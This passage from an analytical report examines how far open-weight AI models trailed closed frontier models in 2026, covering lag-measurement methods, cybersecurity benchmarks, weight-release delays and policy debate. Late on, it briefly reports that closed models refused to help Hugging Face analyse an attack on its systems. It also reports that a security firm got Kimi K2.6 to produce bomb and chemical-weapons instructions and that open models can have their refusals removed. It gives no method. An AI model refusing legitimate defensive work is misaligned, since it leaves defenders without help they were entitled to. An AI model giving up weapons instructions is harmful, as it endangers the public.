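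Washington has been less hostile to open weights in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the Trump administration accused Moonshot while defending open-weight development. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight development. This makes it more likely that American companies would keep publishing if Chinese ones had to stop, though the American models would have to improve.

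### Concessions and forecasts for 2027

One weakness in the case for continued diffusion is that the lag varies widely around its average. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Two months later, it found that GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model, was roughly level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old by then. The lag on CAISI's tests was therefore longer than the four-month average on Epoch AI's index. Another weakness is that all the evidence for continued diffusion predates the rule on rented compute.

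The view that diffusion continues leads to forecasts that could prove wrong. By the end of 2027, open-weight models should have matched every ECI record that closed models set in the first half of that year. At least one of the three strongest open-weight developers should still be publishing weights within a month of a model's launch. If the leading open-weight developer stalls or stops releasing weights, another should take its place within a few months.

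If the compute needed to match a given model falls at MIRI's median rate, a developer with a tenth of K3's training compute should match K3 around May 2027. At Epoch AI's slower rate, that would happen around the end of October. Checking these dates requires a credible estimate of how much compute Moonshot used.

The cybersecurity tests are a harder check, since followers have done worst on restricted skills. If those skills spread like the others, an open-weight model should gain full control on about 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks by July 2027, a year after K3 did so on none. If open-weight models keep pace on general benchmarks but remain near zero on ExploitBench, diffusion will have continued for the abilities that leaders sell and slowed for those they hold back.

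## How far open-weight models trail, and how the lag is measured

The forecasts on both sides depend on how far open-weight models lag. Published figures for 2026 range from four to ten months. Part of that spread is real, since open models are further behind in some skills than in others. The rest comes from which tests evaluators choose and how they decide that one model has matched another.

### Computing a lag

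An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model to match or exceed its score. Epoch AI publishes enough scores and release dates for its capabilities index, the ECI, to calculate this by hand. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scores 152.0 and came out on June 16, 2026. The first closed model to reach that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.1 and came out on November 18, 2025. GLM-5.2's lag is therefore 210 days, or almost seven months.

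The score gap is the difference between the scores of the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same day. When GLM-5.2 came out, the best closed model on the index was Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, a gap of 10.5 points.

The table repeats both calculations for seven open-weight models, each of which had the highest open-weight score on the index when it came out.

| Open-weight model | Release | Score | First closed model to reach it | Lag in months | Score gap that day |
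|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 | 10.5 |
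| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

R1's lag is much shorter on this index than on SemiAnalysis' reasoning tests. R1 outscored o1-preview on the index from the start, so its lag is measured from the full o1, which OpenAI had released a month before R1.

The lag in months and the gap in scores can move in opposite directions, because the number of months a gap represents depends on how fast the frontier is rising. Between Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6, the lag shortened while the score gap grew. Epoch found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models that do not reason at length. A seven-point gap equals a lag of six months at 14 points a year and 14 months at six points a year. Someone who looks only at scores could therefore conclude that followers are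 falling behind when their lag in months has not changed.

The lag also depends heavily on the week in which it is measured, because it grows until an open developer releases a more capable model. By July 15, 2026, it had grown from GLM-5.2's 6.9 months to 7.9 months. The next day, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. Counting from the publication of K3's weights instead of its announcement would add 11 days.

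### Epoch AI's averages

Averaging the lag over time smooths out its jumps. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed by about a year. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of about three months since January 2023. At least part of that drop must come from a change of method, since the later average also covers 2023 and 2024.

For its October 2025 estimate, Epoch plotted the best closed-model score and the best open-weight score over time. It measured the lag as the horizontal distance between the two lines at every score both had reached. The lag averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The vertical distance, or score gap, averaged seven points, with an interval of zero to 14.

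Epoch treated two scores as equal if the difference between them was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, therefore counted as matching GPT-4, which scored 126, about 14 months later. Sometimes there was no gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

In May 2026 Epoch AI published a new estimate with a different procedure:

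1. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, find the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. Look back through the models that have held the overall record, and find the latest date on which the record holder was not significantly better than that open-weight model.
3. Count the days that have passed since then.
4. Average the counts for all the days.

The average lag was four months. The score gap averaged eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of seven to 11.

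The May procedure is better suited to detecting a slowdown than the October one, which left out records set by closed models that no open-weight model had yet matched. In the May version, the count for a stalled open-weight model rises by one every day, so a pause in releases lengthens the lag immediately.

### How eight points can equal four months

If the frontier rises by 14 or 15 points a year, an eight-point gap should take 6.4 to 6.9 months to close, but Epoch reports four months. Both figures can be right because Epoch allows for ties when it measures time but not when it measures scores.

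To decide whether an open-weight model has caught up, Epoch repeatedly draws a random sample from its benchmark results and recalculates the index from each sample. This technique, called bootstrapping, shows how much the scores depend on which results happen to be available. Epoch counts the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it beats an older record holder in at least 5% of the samples, even if its score is lower.

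Kimi K2.6's measured lag depends on how close a score must be to count as level with the frontier. On May 28, 2026, the last day of the study, it was the best open-weight model, with 151.6 points in that edition of the index, 7.8 points behind the best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which had 159.4. Under a strict rule, the frontier passed Kimi K2.6's level when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, 191 days before May 28, so the lag is 6.3 months. But Gemini 3 Pro was less than two points ahead of Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.2 Pro, the next record holder, was less than three points ahead. If Kimi K2.6 counts as level with both, but not with the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic released on February 5, 2026, the lag is 112 days, or 3.7 months.

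When Epoch dropped the allowance for ties and required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag was six months, close to what the eight-point gap implies. The small difference is unsurprising, since the published figures are rounded and the frontier rises in steps.

The allowance for ties is reasonable because the index is not precise enough to rank models one point apart. But a model with few test results has an uncertain score, so it ties with stronger models more easily. If evaluators tested open-weight models more thoroughly, the measured lag could grow even though the models had not changed. The lag with or without the allowance can be used to judge whether diffusion is slowing, as long as a four-month figure from one version is not compared with a six-month figure from the other.

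### Cybersecurity and other single skills

An index that combines many tests can hide large differences between skills. Evaluators have looked most closely at cybersecurity, where the lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can run an equally capable model without safeguards.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it reported that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in two ways.

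One evaluation used 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for people with little security knowledge to problems for experts with more than ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other was a set of simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The main one is a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber capability even when new. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, outside the range in AISI's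 headline.

The range of four to seven months reflects GLM-5.2's different results on two kinds of test, not a margin of error. AISI gave less weight to the simulated networks because it has fewer of them and because a model may stall there from poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an independent evaluation, also judged the model's cyber capabilities to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On CAISI's general tests, the lag was six months. CAISI uses item response theory to combine its test results. This statistical method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so CAISI can compare models that have not all taken the same tests.

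Later estimates of the lag were no shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an October 2026 estimate based on a separate index of cyber skills. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The October estimate is consistent with open-weight developers finding those jumps harder to match, but Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the difference between their estimates may not reflect a change in the lag.

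A model's measured lag can depend on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known vulnerabilities. It beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it showed no lag on that test. On ExploitBench, the browser test from the Kimi K3 evaluation, GLM-5.3 ranked third, behind those two, among the models Z.ai tested. A company that tests its rivals through their public services may also understate their abilities, because safeguards block some of the answers.

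Outside security, Epoch tested how well models reason about assembling IKEA furniture, using 60 photographs of three builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. If the rise was steady, that lag would equal about 36 points, which most users would notice. The same lag might be hard to see on a test where the best scores rise slowly.

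### One finding, two headlines

AISI found that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten, which could support a headline about their being behind or about their getting closer. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) chose the latter, but the article left out the earlier range that would justify the phrase. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* used the low end of the current range in its headline and gave both ranges in the article. Neither headline is false. In May, Epoch had found a four-month lag on its general index and called it "slightly larger" than before. A reader who saw only the Epoch and AISI summaries might have thought that diffusion was slowing in May and accelerating by August, but the two institutes had measured different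 skills and compared them with different past periods.

### Tests that developers can prepare for

Developers can tune their models to do well on the public benchmarks that customers and the press look at. They may also train on test questions by accident, because the questions are on the internet. If open-weight developers do either of these more than closed developers, public benchmarks will make the lag look shorter than it is.

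*How far behind are open models?* (2026), by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It uses about 110 comparisons from 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, the team set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. In the spring of 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

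These numbers are not directly comparable with Epoch's four months, because the team records the wait for every threshold that an open-weight model crosses, whereas Epoch measures how old the model's overall level is. On Epoch's index, for example, Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to outscore Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, after waits of 7.9, 7.1 and 5.3 months respectively, but K3's overall level was only 4.4 months old. Forecasting when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model requires the longer numbers.

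The difference between the public and private benchmarks is more informative, because the team used one method for both. It may still be too large. Evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score. Some of the private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions, and commercial providers receive the ARC-AGI puzzle questions when evaluators test their models. Both could raise the scores of closed models. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made most of the judgements about which comparisons to include, though the team reviewed them and overruled some. The team suspects that the lag on real work is even longer than on private tests, since developers inevitably train on the kinds of task that make good benchmarks.

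CAISI's results support the same conclusion and are harder to dispute. On its private PortBench, which tests models on rewriting programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, they scored 75.3% and 81.0%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which would make the lag two months at most. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse on PortBench than Claude Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old.

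Easy tests also make the lag look smaller. CAISI gave GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and three American models three mathematics tests, and every score was between 95% and 100%. GLM-5.2 outscored Mythos Preview on one of them. Scores this close to the maximum can't show how far apart the models are. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it, so the prompt affected scores more than the choice of model did.

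### Leads that nobody has matched or seen

Open-weight models have sometimes not yet matched a closed model when an evaluator publishes, as with o1 on WeirdML in 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 had by then roughly caught up with DeepSeek but not passed it.

*How far behind are open models?* dates each lag by the arrival of the open-weight model rather than the closed one. Every lag it counts has therefore already ended and can be compared with earlier ones. However, the figure measures how long recently ended leads lasted, and gives no direct information about those that began this spring. When Kimi K3 appeared, GPT-5.4 Pro's score had gone unmatched for 4.4 months, and GPT-5.5 Pro's for almost three.

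Other leads are missing from the data because, as Epoch notes, closed developers do not always release their most capable models and Epoch can score only models with enough public results. The restricted Claude Mythos Preview has no score on the general index, although CAISI found it well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the available points on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2.

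Measuring the lag from release dates also leaves out the time between training and release. SemiAnalysis estimates that the lag behind Anthropic's Fable would be almost four months longer if measured from the end of its training. Open developers delay their releases too, which offsets part of this difference. The delays would distort a trend only if one side's grew faster than the other's. For example, if closed developers spent longer on safety tests, the published lag could shrink even though open developers were no faster.

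### New editions of the index

Epoch recalculates the whole index as results arrive, and the changes can be as large as the gaps people want to track. Kimi K2 scored 134.8 in the October 2025 edition, 15 points below GPT-5, and 140.6 in the May 2026 edition, nine points below, though neither model had changed. Among other differences, Epoch scored each reasoning setting of a model separately in October but gave all of a model's settings a single score in May.

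Smaller revisions also affect the measured gap. Between the May edition and one that covers models up to August 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 to 161.7, while Kimi K2.6's fell from 151.6 to 151.0. This widened the gap between them from 7.8 points to 10.7, an increase equal to about two and a half months of frontier progress. Kimi K2.6's lag under the strict rule stayed the same, because Gemini 3 Pro was still the first closed model to reach its level. Revisions tend to affect lags less than score gaps because a lag depends mainly on the order of the models, but a small revision can shift a lag by months if two models swap places.

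### Why the figures cannot yet show a trend

Some readers of this evidence think the measurements are too few and too different to tell whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Four evaluators have measured it more than once, and their results conflict on the direction.

| Evaluator and tests | Earlier figure | Later figure | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | 3.5 months, for January 2023–October 2025 | 4 months, for January–May 2026 | Longer |
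| AISI, cybersecurity | 6–10 months, for models released January–September 2025 | 4–7 months, for two models released April–June 2026 | Shorter |
| CAISI, general tests | 8 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 | 6 months, for GLM-5.2 in June 2026 | Shorter |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 17 benchmarks | Smallest lag, around January 2025 | 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 on private ones, in spring 2026 | Longer |

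People most often cite the rise in Epoch's estimate of the lag from three months to four, but this can't be distinguished from no change. The earlier estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, and its confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months includes four. Epoch gave no interval for the later estimate, which covers only five months and uses a different procedure. The ranges for the score gaps, seven points and then eight, also overlap.

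The lag has grown since January 2025 on most measures, but that month is an unusual starting point. DeepSeek had just published R1, the quickest catch-up on record, so almost any later lag would look long in comparison. In the calculations from Epoch's index above, the lag rises from 1.1 months for R1 to 6.7 for Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The next four lags are 5.7, 5.0, 6.9 and 4.4 months, with no obvious trend. Someone who starts from November 2025 could argue that open-weight models are catching up faster.

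The studies also provide fewer independent observations than their number suggests. AISI, CAISI and Epoch all based their mid-2026 results on a handful of models from three Chinese companies, and one strong release from any of those companies would have changed every row of the table. CAISI's two figures are two months apart and concern different developers, so they show only that Z.ai had a better model in June than DeepSeek had in April.

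By a rough calculation, the average lag would have to grow from 3.5 months to about 6.5, with the same allowance for ties, before Epoch's method could detect the change. The October 2025 interval extends about 2.1 months on either side of its middle. If a new estimate were equally uncertain and its errors independent, the two would have to differ by about three months (2.1 × √2) for the difference to be significant at the same level. A real increase of one or two months could therefore go undetected for some time. Epoch could detect smaller changes if it recalculated the lag for every past month with one procedure and one edition of the index, which would remove the errors that come from changing methods.

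## Whether leading developers still publish their weights, and how late

People who want to run a near-frontier model themselves must wait for a developer to match the frontier, and then for that developer to post the weights. Published lags mostly measure the first wait, because Epoch dates a model from its launch. By that measure, Kimi K3 trailed the frontier by 4.4 months, and Moonshot posted the weights 11 days after launch. If Moonshot had held them for 71 days, as Meta did with one of its models in 2026, the full wait would have been 6.7 months, but the published lag would still have been 4.4. A change of that size could easily go unnoticed in Epoch's averages, so weight releases are worth tracking directly.

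The claim that developers now publish less, or later, is vague without a specific measure. Possible measures are how many leading developers publish their weights, how far each developer's published model trails its own best, how many days after opening the paid service the developer releases the weights, and what the model's licence and size allow people to do with it.

| Developer and model | Service opened | Weights posted | Days between | Licence |
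|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | — | August 2025 | — | Apache 2.0 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | None | — | Closed |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5, 2026 | October 15, 2026, as Muse Spark Open | 71 | Muse Model License |
| Meta, Muse Glimmer | — | August 10, 2026 | — | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | April 2026 | — | — | — |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | — | — | — |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | August 28, 2026 | 14 | — |
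| Z.ai, GLM-5.4 | November 23, 2026 | Promised without a date | — | — |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | 11 | — |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | — | By early November 2026 | — | — |
| Mistral, Large 4 | — | By early November 2026 | — | — |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.8-27B | — | 2026 | — | — |
| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | November 16, 2026 | None | — | Closed |

### How many publish, and what they keep back

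Of nine leading developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral), all but Anthropic offer some model for download. In November 2026, only Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral offered their flagships. The American flagships and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max were closed, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Z.ai had not yet posted the weights for GLM-5.4. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Moonshot and Mistral had posted weights for their latest large models in the same week.

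The number of developers publishing weights can rise while diffusion slows. In early December, Amazon unveiled its first open-weight model and Nvidia was preparing to expand its Nemotron family, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*. New publishers widen access to the frontier only if their models are close to it. They may also depend on existing publishers. The Manhattan Institute notes that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 build on Chinese models.

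Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on September 1 the four highest-scoring models in Artificial Analysis' index were closed and the next four were open. The report's charts have a separate category for weights that a developer has promised but not released. Counting those weights as released would record a delay as a publication.

The gap between a developer's best model and the best model whose weights it has published is more informative. If both models have ECI scores and the frontier rises 14 points a year, a gap of g points equals about 12g/14 months of progress. A published model that scores 3.5 points below the developer's best is therefore about three months behind. OpenAI counts as a publisher because of gpt-oss, but it launched GPT-6.2 Astra 15 months later and sells it only through its own service and API. Unless OpenAI has published a stronger model since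 gpt-oss, its open and closed models are more than a year apart.

### What people can do with the file

Apache 2.0, the licence of gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer, lets anyone use, change and sell a model with few conditions. The Manhattan Institute found that, among releases above 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models and 29% of American ones used Apache 2.0 or the similarly permissive MIT licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the terms of its larger model as "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free", which implies that some developers cannot. None of the 16 developers on Mozilla's list of notable open releases published the details of its training data, and no licence on the list makes up for that.

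A model's size limits its use as much as its licence does. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Meta says it runs on two Apple Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 16 bits per parameter the model would take up 1,632 gigabytes, so it has to be compressed to fit into their combined maximum of 1,024 gigabytes. At eight bits per parameter it takes up 816 gigabytes.

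The model's speed depends on the 42 billion parameters it activates for each token, which take up 42 gigabytes at eight bits. Meta gives the chip's memory speed as 1.2 terabytes a second, so two machines working in turn could produce at most about 29 tokens a second. Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte download would not fit on them.

Muse Glimmer has only 30 billion parameters, and Meta distilled it from its larger Muse models, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Far more people can run a model this small, which makes it valuable for privacy and cost, but it does little to spread frontier capability.

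### Meta's reversals

Meta's case shows that it is hard to judge a developer's intentions from one release. Its Llama models had made it the best-known American publisher of weights. On April 8, 2026, it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, as a proprietary product. But according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said at the time that the Muse family would also include new open-source models.

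Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said Meta kept Muse Spark closed for safety reasons. Meta had reviewed the model's biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and the risk of losing control of it. Before Meta added safeguards, the model's chemical and biological capabilities crossed Meta's "high risk" threshold, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Wang said the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Meta also told reporters that it hoped to open future versions, according to a Claw Times article that drew on CNBC.

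The newsletter article *Life After Llama* described the launch as a pivot away from open weights, and Ars Technica pointed out that Llama's reception among users and its results in independent rankings had been middling.

Four months later, Meta reversed course. It launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model on August 5, then promised on August 10, the day it released Muse Glimmer, to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026). Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that they would come in "the next few weeks", but Meta took more than nine weeks to release them.

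When Muse Spark Open arrived on October 15, it was no longer Meta's best model. TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı* reported that only days earlier Meta had announced a new closed model, which the company compared to the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) adds that Meta's stronger Muse Wonder models remain available only through its API. In Meta's own comparison, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test and Kimi K3 scored 85, although Meta's model did better at choosing and using tools. Kimi K3's weights had been available since July, so Meta's delay probably made little difference to people who wanted the best downloadable coding model.

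Meta's stated reason fits these events, since the company gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training and says that it met the thresholds for release. A commercial reason fits equally well, because Meta published the model once it had something better to sell. Meta was selling Muse Spark in the meantime, but that doesn't rule out the safety explanation, because a company can block dangerous requests on its own servers but can't stop users from stripping the safeguards out of a downloaded model. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed.

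### Why developers publish

Developers that publish their weights gain users who would not or could not buy access. Consensus Drift draws on an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, which its author helped compile for CNAS. Of the 50 language-model projects in the index, at least 23 build on an existing open-weight model. They disclose 36 base models, of which 14 are versions of Llama and five are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Only one of these projects used Qwen before 2025, but one more adopted it in each quarter of that year, including projects in Thailand and the United Arab Emirates.

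Publishing weights also helps Chinese developers get around weak sales abroad, because foreign customers who distrust a service run from China can run the same model on their own servers or buy it from an American host. In the latest week that UA.News reported in December, Chinese laboratories accounted for 73% of the tokens on OpenRouter, which passes software developers' requests to many models. They are much weaker among consumers. American models had 81% of the app-download market in the third quarter, according to a Lowy Institute analysis cited by UA.News. Openness seems to attract people who build software more than people who use chatbots, though price matters too, and OpenRouter's figures include closed Chinese models.

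Companies that sell chips or hosting gain from other people's models as well as their own. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), every additional model can create demand for Nvidia's chips. The same applies to Amazon, which rents out computers. UA.News reports that Wei Sun of the research firm Counterpoint cautioned that it is uncertain whether open models will bring these companies lasting revenue.

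Meta sells neither chips nor much hosting. Patience interprets its return to open weights as a way to get its AI onto hardware it does not control. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* instead cites the rising cost of running AI and businesses' desire to control their models. Both accounts are analysts' inferences, but they help explain why Meta began with a model small enough to run on a laptop.

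### Why they hold weights back

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with servers can sell the model, and competition among hosts pushes its price towards the cost of computing. The developer then has to recover its training costs from a business in which it has no special advantage. Delaying publication makes it the only seller for a time. A delay of 11 or 14 days brings in little revenue, while a longer one brings in more but risks losing customers to another developer that publishes sooner. If fewer developers published their weights, that risk would fall and long delays would become more attractive to those that still did.

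Safety findings give developers another reason to wait. Z.ai said GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities had advanced faster than expected during post-training, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). When Anthropic tested the model on ExploitBench, it completed a full attack in 50 of 410 attempts, nearly as many as Claude Mythos Preview's 56. Z.ai had already posted the weights by then, whereas Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. Three months later, Z.ai said it would do more safety work before publishing GLM-5.4.

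American laboratories withhold weights partly because they fear distillation. Governments can also intervene. CNAS (2026) notes that in July China's Commerce Ministry discussed limits on overseas access, including a bar on public release, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Z.ai is holding back GLM-5.4 because of safety, revenue or political caution. How fast capabilities spread depends more on the length of the delay than on the reason for it, although the reason affects whether other developers will also withhold weights.

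### The July letter

On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, while the Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese models. The letter had 25 signatories at first and later more than 200, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*.

The signatories argue that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training their own, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but say defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to those attackers use. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models,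 but do not promise to publish any weights themselves.

That omission matters because a developer can support other companies' right to publish weights while keeping its own best model private. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing a position opposed to that of open-model advocates. OpenAI and Google both signed the letter on July 25, and both launched closed flagships in November.

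Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a July 27 post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He worries most that an authoritarian government, above all China's, will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. In his view, this danger does not depend on whether the government publishes its models, and the most dangerous one might be a secret model built for the army.

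Amodei's secondary worry is misuse. He considers open weights potentially riskier than closed ones because developers cannot monitor or withdraw a downloaded model, and guardrails on it are difficult to maintain. But he thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He prefers tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

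Amodei also disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence would take years. He wants tests before release to settle the question.

The evidence so far is mixed. When Hugging Face tried to analyse an attack on its systems in July, the closed frontier models refused to help, so it used GLM-5.2 on its own servers. That supports the signatories' position, at least for cybersecurity. However, Mindgard got Kimi K2.6 to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons in a week. Neither case tests Amodei's point about biology, which depends on what future models can do.

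Critics say Anthropic's position serves its business. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, found Anthropic's missing signature more interesting than the others, The Next Web reported. David Sacks, a White House adviser, warned that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect large companies from competition. Amodei replied that a ban would have protected his company, but that this had never been his goal. His proposed tests would apply to Anthropic too. Yet two of his three measures, on chips and distillation, would mainly burden Chinese developers, who publish the strongest open-weight models. His programme could therefore slow diffusion without restricting open weights.

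### A schedule for releases

American laboratories want Congress to exempt them from parts of antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting this "safe harbor" on the condition that they publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have assessed the risks. The institute argues that American releases are now voluntary one-offs, so software developers cannot plan around them and turn to Chinese models.

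The bargain would also make delays easier to identify, because missing a scheduled date would be clear evidence of one. Today, if a company hasn't promised a release date, there is no deadline to measure a delay against.

Whether laboratories would accept depends on how much they value the exemption compared with the exclusivity they would give up. The institute concedes that few models are strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and harmless to the intellectual property of existing firms. Fewer will qualify as Chinese open models improve. American laboratories would be most willing to publish their old models, but Moonshot or Z.ai may already offer better ones.

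### Noise and trend

Single announcements were a poor guide to Meta's plans in 2026. The closed launch of Muse Spark in April looked like the end of Meta's open weights, but in August the company promised to return to them. The return was only partial, because in October Meta kept its best model closed. Predictions about China have also been unreliable. Observers have speculated since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 that Beijing would force its developers to close, "yet the open releases have kept coming", according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). Beijing's draft export controls came two months after that article, so the prediction may still come true, but it was a poor guide for the first 19 months.

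The delay before a developer publishes a model's weights and the score gap between its best model and its published ones are harder to misread than its intentions, because they rest on dates and scores. Either measure can still mislead when used alone. A developer can cut the delay to zero by postponing the paid launch until the weights are ready, or by publishing only a small model. It can shrink the gap by keeping its best model entirely private, so that nobody can score it. Evaluators should therefore consider both measures together with the lag behind the frontier. They should also count delays that have not yet ended, as they do records that have not yet been matched.

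The record so far is too short to show a trend. DeepSeek released R1's weights at launch, Moonshot released K3's 11 days after launch, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's after 14 days, but these developers have different habits. GLM-5.4 allows a better comparison because Z.ai also made GLM-5.3. Its delay will exceed GLM-5.3's if Z.ai has not posted the weights by December 7, 2026, and will exceed Meta's 71 days if they are still missing after February 2, 2027. Even then, people who run their own models would lose little if Kimi K3.1 Pro, which they can already download, turned out to be stronger than GLM-5.4.

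## Government restrictions on releasing or exporting model weights

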